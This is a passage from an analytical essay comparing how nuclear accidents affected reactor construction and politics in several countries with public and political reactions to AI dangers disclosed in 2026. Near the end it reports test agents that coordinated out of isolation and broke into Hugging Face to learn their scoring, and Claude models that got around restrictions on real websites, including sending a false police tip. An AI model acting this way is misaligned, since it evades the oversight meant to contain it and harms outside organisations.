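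Only seven of the 110 bills that Makarin and colleagues list concerned the construction, licensing or closure of plants. The largest group, 28 bills, concerned nuclear waste. They give a 1979–80 proposal to establish permanent waste repositories as an example of an anti-nuclear bill. But a repository could have helped the industry, because California had barred new plants until the federal government settled what to do with the waste. If they labelled other waste bills the same way, some of the votes they count as anti-nuclear may have been pro-nuclear.

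They also compared donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies with those from companies outside the energy industry. Fossil-fuel donations rose by about 40 percent relative to the others in the 1986 election cycle and stayed almost 50 percent higher until 1998. Both estimates are statistically weak, and they mostly reflect more companies giving rather than larger gifts. The accident also came 16 months into the two-year 1986 cycle. Csereklyei recounts that the oil price collapsed around then, after Saudi Arabia tripled its output. American oil companies therefore had many reasons besides nuclear power to seek help from Congress that year.

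A much larger rise, about 145 percent, followed Fukushima. By then the Supreme Court had loosened the limits on corporate political spending, and fracking had given oil and gas companies far more at stake in Washington. Either change could explain much of the increase.

Donations and votes were linked after 1986 but not before, and the link deserves attention. It cannot explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, since they had stopped before the voting data begin. At most, the donations helped deny the industry support that might have revived it, and they didn't do so reliably, since Congress approved loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors in 2005.

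### Newspapers

Makarin and colleagues then collected the three most widely read daily newspapers in each state for the months around the Chernobyl accident. They used ChatGPT to identify advertisements and to judge whether articles about nuclear energy were negative. Fossil-fuel companies did not advertise more after the accident. The researchers think the companies had no time to, because they book advertising well in advance and the heavy coverage lasted only weeks.

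After Chernobyl, newspapers that already relied more on fossil-fuel advertising turned more strongly against nuclear power. A newspaper with twice the share of this advertising published roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles. Before the accident, newspapers with more and less of it had followed similar trends.

Local readership is a simpler explanation for this pattern than editors' wish to please advertisers, though both are possible. Newspapers with many oil and coal advertisements tend to serve places where people work in those industries, and these readers may have welcomed bad news about a competitor. The pattern also appears for job advertisements alone, which are a good sign of a local industry and an unlikely way to buy coverage. Either way, the fossil-fuel economy seems to have influenced what people read about Chernobyl. How much it influenced their opinions is unknown, because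 the study does not measure them.

### Miners' unions and the British Parliament

The most convincing evidence that a rival group used the accident comes from Britain. Its coal miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. The miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, so it is clear who represented them.

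Makarin and colleagues used machine learning to classify speeches from 1983 to 1989. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by miners' unions gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than they otherwise would have. The average MP gave one about every four years. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs didn't talk more about hospitals, clean water or nuclear weapons either, so a general concern for health and safety doesn't explain the change. In the whole sample, 43 percent of anti-nuclear speeches mentioned coal and only 10 percent mentioned Chernobyl.

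The increase came in 1987, before that year's general election, rather than straight after the accident. In March the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell, on the east coast, after a long public inquiry. The miners' MPs would have had reason to attack that decision even without the Chernobyl accident, though the accident gave them a better argument.

There is little sign that the miners got the restraint on nuclear power they wanted. Parliament rarely voted on the issue, and the Sizewell reactor opened in 1995. The government dropped plans for three more reactors in 1989, but it did so because privatising the electricity industry had exposed how expensive they would be. The number of coal workers fell from 114,000 at the end of 1985 to 49,000 in 1990. The miners had a strong interest in restraining nuclear power but too little influence to do it or to save their own industry.

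### The estimate of 318 million life years

When a country doesn't build a reactor, it usually burns more fuel, and people breathe the smoke. Makarin and colleagues estimate the harm from satellite measurements of haze between 2001 and 2020. Outside China, haze over the city nearest a new plant fell by nearly a fifth after the plant started up. They converted the haze measurements into fine-particle levels, and those into life expectancy, using an index from the University of Chicago. By this calculation, one plant saves 816,058 years of life. They multiplied that by the 389 reactors they believe Chernobyl prevented to get 318 million lost life years worldwide.

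They say the total should not be taken literally, because their pollution data begin fifteen years after Chernobyl and a reactor might have replaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than it does now. The American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025) summarises another version, which puts the loss at 380 million.

Both totals are almost certainly far too high. The figure of 389 counts reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have two or more reactors, so multiplying the two counts much of the benefit more than once. The 389 figure also assumes that reactor growth would have continued at its earlier pace for 38 years. For the United States, the researchers extend that trend and get 173 missing reactors, but at the end of 1978 utilities had only 74 on order that they would never finish, and they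 had cancelled many of those before Chernobyl.

The more modest claim, that Chernobyl did more harm through air pollution than through radiation, is much better supported. Marginal Revolution calls it almost certainly correct, though it says the Chicago index probably exaggerates the harm from pollution. A rough calculation also supports the claim. If Chernobyl's radiation eventually kills 40,000 people, Ian Fairlie's high estimate, and each loses 15 years, the total is 600,000 life years. Even if a plant saves only a tenth of the life years the study estimates, eight plants that countries would have built without the accident would have saved more than that.

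Building few new reactors has another drawback, according to Makarin and colleagues, because countries then keep old ones running for longer. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to those elsewhere. The researchers used records of past incidents to predict risk from a reactor's age and design, and found that predicted risk also rose more in democracies. Their prediction doesn't account for improvements in plant operation, such as those American utilities made after Three Mile Island.

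### Whether the anti-nuclear movement was independent

The protests are the obvious reason to doubt that fossil-fuel money explains the opposition to nuclear power. Nobody has shown that a coal company was behind the winegrowers' protest at Wyhl. In Italy, an anti-nuclear motion won almost half the votes at the Communist Party's congress two weeks before Chernobyl, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017).

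Fear could also affect parliament through ordinary voting. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared Swedish municipalities that had received different amounts of radioactive caesium. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that people in places with more fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. Lobbying is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the amount of fallout depended largely on where it rained.

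Makarin and colleagues nevertheless think the fossil-fuel industry influenced much of the environmental campaigning against reactors. They mention that the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth in 1970, and that the Sierra Club accepted $25 million from an energy company between 2007 and 2010. Both examples are weaker than they sound. Atlantic Richfield owned a nuclear fuel manufacturer in 1970, so it did not clearly stand to gain from stopping reactors. The Sierra Club's money came from the gas industry and largely paid for a campaign against coal. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe most gifts to environmental groups, so their general claim is unproven.

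However, several leading environmental thinkers and organisations in the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel" until something cleaner was available, according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020). The paper also finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with more environmentalist politics. Campaigns against coal became much more prominent later, as concern grew about acid rain and then the climate.

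Most likely, the anti-nuclear movement was largely independent and coal companies benefited from it anyway. Activists were already delaying nuclear plants, so the companies had no need to pay them.

### When a rival helps restraint to last

Public fear tends to fade between accidents, as it did in Finland and the United States, but a company that sells a competing fuel has a reason to keep lobbying against nuclear power as long as the two compete. The company can gain millions from each reactor that isn't built, while the cost to each electricity customer may be too small to notice. Fear should therefore influence policy for longer when an organised group profits from restraining the technology, and the same would apply to AI.

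The evidence for this is suggestive. In the American voting data, the link between donations and anti-nuclear votes weakened but persisted in later election cycles. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reported that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. The 2024 text no longer includes that result. The result also has another possible explanation, since a country with plenty of cheap coal has less need for reactors whether or not its mining companies lobby.

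Restraint can also last without a powerful rival, as it seems to have done in Austria, which has abundant hydropower. Political parties can gain from restraint too, not only companies that sell fuel. Research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, described by Csereklyei, found that the parties in Sweden's 1980 referendum acted mainly to protect their image and short-term political interests. After Chernobyl, the Swedish government faced intense public pressure to close reactors sooner but did not speed up the phase-out.

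Rivals can also stop talking about safety when other arguments work better. In 2019, Pennsylvania's legislature considered a bill to support nuclear plants by counting them towards utilities' targets for alternative energy. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's lobby, reportedly organised the opposition under the slogan "No Nuclear Bailouts" and advertised on social media and by post. The bill failed, and the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island closed that September.

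## Why other countries kept building

France, China, Russia and India all kept building reactors after accidents that led other countries to stop, though not always steadily. China approved no new plants for a year and a half after Fukushima, Russia started no new reactor for twenty years after Chernobyl, and France has started only one since 1991. Many people in these countries were frightened too, but their governments paid for the plants or backed the companies that did, and opponents had few ways to stop a reactor once work had begun.

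### France after the oil shock

France had little coal left worth mining and almost no oil or gas. It imported 75 percent of its energy, compared with 58 percent in West Germany, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. After the 1973 oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the country would start 13 large reactors within two years. Parliament did not vote on the plan.

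One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered the reactors from one manufacturer, Framatome, which built a Westinghouse design under licence. EDF bought them in series: 34 of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450. Engineers could apply what they had learned at the previous site, and safety officials could review one design for a whole series. EDF could also borrow heavily because lenders expected the state to back its debt. EDF faced no equivalent of the New York regulator that had stopped Shoreham's owner from charging customers for much of the plant.

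French residents could object at a public inquiry but had no veto. In July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville to protest the construction of an experimental reactor called Superphénix. A police grenade killed a young teacher, and construction continued.

By the mid-1980s reactors produced 65 to 70 percent of French electricity, and EDF sometimes had to reduce their output because it had too much capacity. Csereklyei therefore doubts that Chernobyl caused the fall in French construction that followed. Standard designs also meant that a fault in one reactor could affect many others. In 2022 EDF took more than a dozen reactors offline to look for cracks in their pipes, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in over thirty years during Europe's gas crisis.

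France did adopt some limits on nuclear power after Fukushima. A 2015 law required nuclear power's share of the country's electricity to fall from about three quarters to half by 2025. A later government moved the deadline to 2035, and parliament dropped the target in 2023. Only the two reactors at Fessenheim, France's oldest, closed in the meantime.

### Why similar protests had different results

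In the early 1970s German campaigners looked to France as an example, and French protesters helped occupy the site at Wyhl in 1975. By the end of the 1980s, the few protests still taking place at French plants near the border drew mostly Germans, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt gave the best-known explanation in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. As Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997) sets out, Kitschelt asked how easily outsiders could influence decisions, which depends on such things as the number of parties and the independence of parliament. He also asked how well the state could carry out decisions, which depends on how centralised its administration is, how much of the economy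 it controls and how far its courts follow the government.

He classed France and West Germany as hard for outsiders to influence, so he expected protesters in both to turn to confrontation. But the French state could carry out its plans, while in West Germany the states and courts could delay the government's plans. He classed Sweden as open to outsiders and effective at carrying out policy, so he expected protest there to change policy through normal channels. He classed the United States as open but weak at carrying out policy.

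Delay mattered more than outright legal defeat. Kitschelt notes that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence by the time he wrote. He also argues that the lack of a strong domestic energy industry does not by itself explain why France persisted, since West Germany and Sweden had comparatively weak ones too and both retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

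Honda shares the common criticism that the scheme is too static. French institutions hardly changed between 1975 and 1985, but the French anti-nuclear movement shrank from the largest in Europe to almost nothing. The main change was in the Socialist Party, which had supported the protesters while in opposition. After winning power in 1981, it cancelled a hotly disputed plant at Plogoff in Brittany but continued the rest of the programme almost unaltered. Opponents then had no major party to vote for. In 1997 another Socialist-led government needed the Greens as partners, and it closed Superphénix, twenty years after the march on Creys-Malville.

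In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested these ideas on 18 wealthy democracies in the years before Chernobyl. He calculated the share of planned and existing reactors that each country had cancelled or closed. Division among politicians had the strongest link with that share, while the size of the protests and dependence on imported energy had no significant link.

In Kolb's study of 18 countries, open institutions made no significant difference until he excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear power. Kolb argues that a government with no reactors has spent little and can easily give up its plans. Once a government has invested heavily, opponents can only obstruct construction, and they need courts, regional governments or referendums to do that. This makes sense, but 18 countries are too few to prove it, and politicians may have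 split over nuclear power because a programme was already in trouble.

### Whether opinion caused the outcome

Koopmans and Duyvendak used Chernobyl as a test because its fallout reached several countries within days. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper per country in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Protests surged only in West Germany. German officials in Kehl kept children off the grass, while French officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg said that lettuces very similar to those on the German side were harmless.

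The researchers attribute the difference to politics before the accident. West Germans were already campaigning against a planned nuclear fuel plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the Social Democrats supported them. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated there. In France all the major parties backed nuclear power, so nobody with much influence contradicted the government's reassurances.

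They also argue that public opinion followed the fate of the nuclear programme. The table combines their figures on nuclear power's share of electricity with their polling figures. An opinion figure above zero means that more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Share planned in 1974 | Share in 1988 | Opinion, 1978 | Opinion, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
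| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| Britain | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and much more hostile than the Italians, yet France built its reactors while Denmark and Italy gave up. Early public hostility therefore does not explain the outcome. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change policy.

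It is harder to accept that opinion followed policy in every country. Italy voted against nuclear power only in November 1987, so opinion there probably turned before the decision. Kolb points out that the 1974 plans are also a poor baseline, because several governments enlarged their programmes soon afterwards. But it is plausible that opinion followed policy in France, where people may have stopped objecting to something they could not change.

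### China's pause after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami, China's cabinet stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of every reactor running or under construction. The country had 13 reactors in operation and about twice as many being built, and work on most of the unfinished ones continued.

The cabinet lifted the freeze in October 2012. It required new plants to meet the latest safety standards and, for the time being, allowed them only on the coast. Three inland projects, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, had already begun site preparation and remain on hold. Inland plants would draw cooling water from rivers that supply drinking water to millions of people downstream and can run low in a drought. In 2012 a county government across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site publicly demanded that the project stop.

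China's pause had a lasting effect. Before Fukushima, officials had planned for 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 and were considering 70 to 80, according to Csereklyei. They later settled on 58 and reached about 50. Some of the shortfall came from technical trouble with new reactor designs and slower growth in demand. Even so, China may have given up more capacity by 2020 than the roughly 8 gigawatts that Germany closed at once in 2011.

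Protests have occasionally stopped nuclear projects in China too. In 2013 officials in the southern city of Jiangmen dropped plans for a uranium-processing plant within days of a march by about a thousand people. But work on the plant had not started, and Chinese protesters have no independent court or opposition party through which to delay a reactor for years.

By 2026 China had 61 reactors operating and nearly 40 under construction, about half the world total. State-owned companies build them, using a small number of designs, and state banks lend most of the money. Ordering the same model year after year also keeps suppliers and welders in practice, which American utilities did not do.

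### Russia and the countries under the fallout

Chernobyl did stop construction in the Soviet Union, partly because censorship was easing. Residents campaigned against plants near their homes, and the authorities abandoned several, including one in Crimea that was well advanced. In the Russian region of Kostroma, 87 percent of voters rejected a planned plant in a 1996 referendum. By then the Soviet economy had collapsed, demand for electricity had fallen and the government had little money for reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the halt came from fear.

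Russia finished some half-built reactors in these years, but Csereklyei dates its first new construction after Chernobyl to 2006. By then oil and gas income had restored the state's finances, and political opposition had become more difficult. In 2007 the government brought the industry together in a state corporation, Rosatom, which builds reactors at home and sells them abroad.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, can offer a country the reactor, the fuel and the loan in one contract. Russia is lending Egypt $25 billion for four reactors, about 85 percent of their cost. In Turkey, Rosatom itself is paying for most of a four-reactor plant and will sell the electricity. Countries with little money or nuclear experience can therefore start a nuclear programme without first solving the financing problem that stopped American utilities.

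Even the countries hit hardest by Chernobyl returned to nuclear power. Ukraine's parliament imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990 but lifted it in 1993, when the newly independent country was struggling to pay for imported fuel. Ukraine then completed three reactors and kept the last working reactor at Chernobyl running until December 2000. Belarus, which received more of the fallout than any other country, opened its first nuclear power plant in 2020, with Russian reactors and a Russian loan.

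### India and the protests at Kudankulam

India had nearly finished the first of two Russian reactors at Kudankulam, on the coast of Tamil Nadu, when the Fukushima reactors melted down. People in the nearby fishing villages remembered the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which had struck the same coast. In late summer 2011 they began hunger strikes and blocked the roads to the plant. In September the state cabinet asked the national government to suspend work until it had calmed the villagers' fears.

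The suspension lasted about six months. In March 2012, a day after a local by-election, the state government withdrew its objection and promised 5 billion rupees for development in the area. Police brought sedition charges against thousands of protesters, and that September they used tear gas to break up a large demonstration. Police shot and killed a fisherman during the unrest. The Supreme Court allowed the plant to open in May 2013, subject to safety conditions, and the first reactor began supplying power that October. Construction has since begun on four more reactors at the site.

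Repression is only part of the explanation. Tamil Nadu had long daily power cuts in 2012, which gave other residents a reason to want the plant, and the government had already spent most of the money. Russia was also supposed to build reactors at Haripur in West Bengal, but work had not begun when a new state government refused the project in August 2011, and it never went ahead. This fits Kolb's point that opponents find it easier to stop a plan than a programme on which money has already been spent.

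### How long each accident's effect lasted

The panel study by Csereklyei, which found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide and Three Mile Island did not, also estimates how long each accident's effect lasted in each country. She used an equation of this form:

log(starts this year) = a + b × log(starts last year) + c × log(energy use last year) + d × accident

"Starts" means the total capacity of the reactors that began construction. "Accident" equals 1 from the year of the accident until some later year and 0 after that, and the full equation has one such term for each accident. She kept the end years that fitted best, so an accident's effect can end at different times in different countries, but in the equation it stops suddenly instead of fading.

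These are the main results she draws attention to.

| Country | Accident followed by fewer starts | Last year of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Three Mile Island | 2009, the end of the data |
| Finland | Three Mile Island | 2004 |
| Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico, South Africa | Chernobyl | 2009, the end of the data |
| South Korea | Chernobyl | 2005 |
| India | Chernobyl | 1999 |
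| China | Chernobyl | 1995 |
| Japan | Neither | – |

Csereklyei's journal article *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014) concludes that an accident is likely to have a long-lasting effect in the country where it happens, and possibly in others directly affected. However, the working paper found no pattern linking how long the effect lasted to how far a country's capital is from Chernobyl.

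The end years may not show when an accident's effect ended. China started building two reactors at Daya Bay in 1987 and 1988, although about a million people in neighbouring Hong Kong had signed a petition against them after Chernobyl. It started no more until 1996, so the equation puts the end of Chernobyl's effect in 1995. India started building four reactors in 1989 and 1990, then none until 2000. In both countries, the supposed effect of the accident may just be a gap between batches of orders. The method also implies that a small Swiss accident in 1969 held back Chinese construction until 2004, a result Csereklyei herself considers implausible.

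The worldwide effect of Chernobyl is better supported, but it isn't certain. Csereklyei allowed for a general downward trend in construction and used a stricter test in 2014 slides with the same title. The estimated fall in construction starts then shrinks from more than half to about 40 percent. If the accident had no effect, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. These percentages are rough because the typical country started no reactors in most of the years studied.

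### What the builders had in common

Csereklyei expects construction to continue where demand is growing, energy supply is insecure and the state owns the plants. France in the 1970s fits that description well, and Japan and South Korea partly fit it. Construction also seems more likely to continue where few institutions can block it. But none of these conditions separates the countries that kept building from those that stopped.

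India kept building even though it has many veto points, including state governments, active courts and competitive elections. Austria and Denmark had fairly closed institutions by Kolb's measure, yet they gave up nuclear power. A government that faces few veto points can more easily carry out its plans or cancel them.

A government can pay years of interest on an unfinished plant, so state finance removes the problem that ruined many American projects. But Italy stopped building after Chernobyl even though it had a state-owned national utility much like EDF. In Finland, utilities and industrial electricity users jointly owned the company that started building a reactor in 2005, and they shared the plant's output and costs.

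The evidence that countries built reactors because they lacked fuel is mixed. In Csereklyei's main results, countries that imported more of their energy built more reactors, but the link weakens under the stricter test, and Kolb found no link. Denmark depended more on imported energy than any other country in the table of opinion and nuclear plans, yet its parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985. China, India and Russia kept building despite their enormous coal reserves. Russia also has gas, and using reactors at home leaves it more to sell abroad.

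Growing demand is a better-supported explanation. Csereklyei estimates that 1 percent more energy use was followed by 0.3 to 1.3 percent more reactor construction. China used about twice as much electricity in 2024 as in 2011, so closing reactors or refusing new ones would have meant getting even more power from other sources. Russia is the exception because it resumed building in 2006, when it used less electricity than in 1990.

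The conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. Political agreement was probably at least as important as any of them. The main French parties agreed on nuclear power after 1981, and the Chinese and Russian governments faced no opposition that could replace them. Italy had a state utility and a fuel shortage, but its programme ended after it lost political agreement.

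### Whether one country's restraint affected others

Countries mostly use the electricity from their reactors at home or sell it to their neighbours. A country that stopped building reactors paid more for fuel or had dirtier air, but it did not immediately lose a military or technological contest, which is what governments fear in the AI race between the United States and China. This made stopping easier and gave other countries little reason to speed up.

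Csereklyei's equation cannot test for such effects, because it does not include what other countries were building. But there are some signs that restraint in one country helped others. Italy's exit gave EDF a customer for its surplus electricity. Westinghouse had gone nearly thirty years without a lasting US order when it sold four AP1000 reactors to China in 2007 and agreed to hand over the technology. The lack of American customers must have weakened its bargaining position. However, China already had French technology from Daya Bay and would very likely have expanded without the deal.

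Restraint in some countries may also have slowed construction in others. Siemens, which had built Germany's reactors, left the nuclear business in 2011 and cited the German phase-out among its reasons. Countries that still wanted to buy reactors had fewer suppliers to choose from, and each cancelled project left the remaining suppliers with less practice.

The clearest long-term effect was on exports. In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies sold or licensed many of the reactors built outside the Soviet bloc. Construction began on 52 reactors worldwide from 2017 to 2024, and all but four were Chinese or Russian designs. Russia leads in exports. Most of the Chinese reactors are in China, and Pakistan is the only other country with Chinese-built power reactors. American restraint contributed to this shift, but so did the cost overruns at Vogtle and the loans Russia offered.

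The United States also came to depend on Russia for fuel. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium used in American reactors. American companies had little reason to build enrichment plants because there were no new reactors to fuel and uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads was cheap. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed exemptions until the end of 2027, because other suppliers could not replace the Russian supply immediately.

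## How the public and politicians reacted to AI dangers disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026 the public learned that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, and that some of the people building such models thought the technology could wipe out humanity. Polls taken that September found that most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, but most of them had already wanted that before the news. By early December politicians had responded with bills, a lawsuit and plans for investigations, but the United States still had no federal limit on frontier AI.

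A disclosure may reveal a danger that has no victims, no location and nothing to photograph, whereas after a reactor accident cameras can show the plant and the people leaving. Of the three reactor accidents, Three Mile Island is the closest match, because it had no detectable victims either and people argued mainly about what could have happened. Chernobyl is a much weaker match, because it killed people within weeks and emptied whole towns. Even at Three Mile Island, about 150,000 people fled the area around the plant, but people cannot get away from an AI model by leaving an area.

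### What came out between July and October

In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

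Although the motive sounds almost harmless, the episode had a lot of what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, because it suggested that the developer could not keep its own agents apart and did not know what they were doing.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on such risks, described a surge of public attention. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk.

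On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case a model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it did no damage, but the police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

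Worry about AI peaked about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas people heard about Three Mile Island on the day it happened. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026), published on 12 September, describes fears of cyberattacks and the end of civilisation intensifying in offices and at dinner tables. British worry was rising too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which refers to a series of warnings that week. A named person, Coxon, giving up a job may have alarmed people more than a report on the behaviour of software. But METR's findings were only weeks old and others were issuing warnings at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the alarm was due to Coxon.

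In 2026 much of the bad news about AI came from the AI companies and their own staff, whereas Metropolitan Edison had played down its nuclear accident and the Soviet government had hidden one. Some AI company leaders also called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but this openness has not made people trust the companies.

### What Americans told pollsters in September

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. As many, or nearly as many,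 said the same about protecting workers, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the two goals equal prominence.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and added that he had no way to control what happened. His response is close to a definition of dread risk. The film seems to give people a story to fit news about AI into, as *The China Syndrome* did for reactors.

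Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were hopeful about what AI could do for science.

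Poll answers depend heavily on the options offered. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. The survey was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. That share is about twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, after the disclosures. The gap probably arose because many people who back a pause when a pollster offers one prefer a slowdown when that is also an option, since support for a pause is very unlikely to have halved in a year of such disclosures. Polls on a reactor moratorium had the same problem in 1979.

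Quinnipiac similarly found that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, while 9 percent opposed them. If a politician wanted to turn the public mood in September into law, standards would win support most easily and a ban least easily.

The poll that Semafor reported needs the most care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, and that voters of both parties thought the American public should decide its future rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would probably choose the billionaires over the public. The poll also came from an interested party, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had targeted during his failed run for Congress.

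### Whether the disclosures changed opinion

Earlier in the year, before the break-in, several pollsters had asked about the pace of AI development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Fox News poll from January, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports one from February, and YouGov (2026) reports one from May.

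| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The September figure is in the middle of the range, but the pollsters asked different questions, which affects the comparison. In Pew's survey 16 percent said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. The Fox News poll is closer to the AP-NORC poll in that respect. The September figure is five points higher than Fox's, which is not much more than chance could produce between two samples of ordinary size. The polls show no large shift towards "too fast", which would have been visible despite these differences.

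Comparisons over time are safer when the polls come from the same pollster. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure had risen to 55 percent by March 2026, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported, and was 53 percent in late September. It therefore rose eleven points in the year before the disclosures and barely changed during the worst of the news. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI had also risen before the disclosures, from 69 to 74 percent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

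Voters also already wanted government control. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77 percent of registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In June, majorities of voters in both parties said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The institute is an advocacy group, but its finding fits what the neutral pollsters found.

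The disclosures may still have had an effect. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, and someone who has just read about rogue agents may fear for humanity and still expect AI to be useful at work. There are signs that answers to more frightening questions have changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Over a period that long, some of the rise among liberals must have come before the disclosures.

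Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved apart on AI. In YouGov's poll at the turn of May and June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Some of the difference may be due to wording, but YouGov's September poll also found a gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The obvious explanation is that President Trump, a Republican, came out against slowing AI down. Koopmans and Duyvendak thought that opinion on reactors often followed politics, and the same may be true of Republican voters' opinion on AI in 2026.

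The public's fears also don't match the disclosures very well. The disclosures were about agents acting on their own, but 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33 percent who were more concerned about autonomous agents. People also worry about losing their jobs to AI, and these different fears call for different laws. For example, a limit on the most capable models would do little to protect a truck driver whose employer can already buy a model good enough to replace him.

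### A fear that few voters put first

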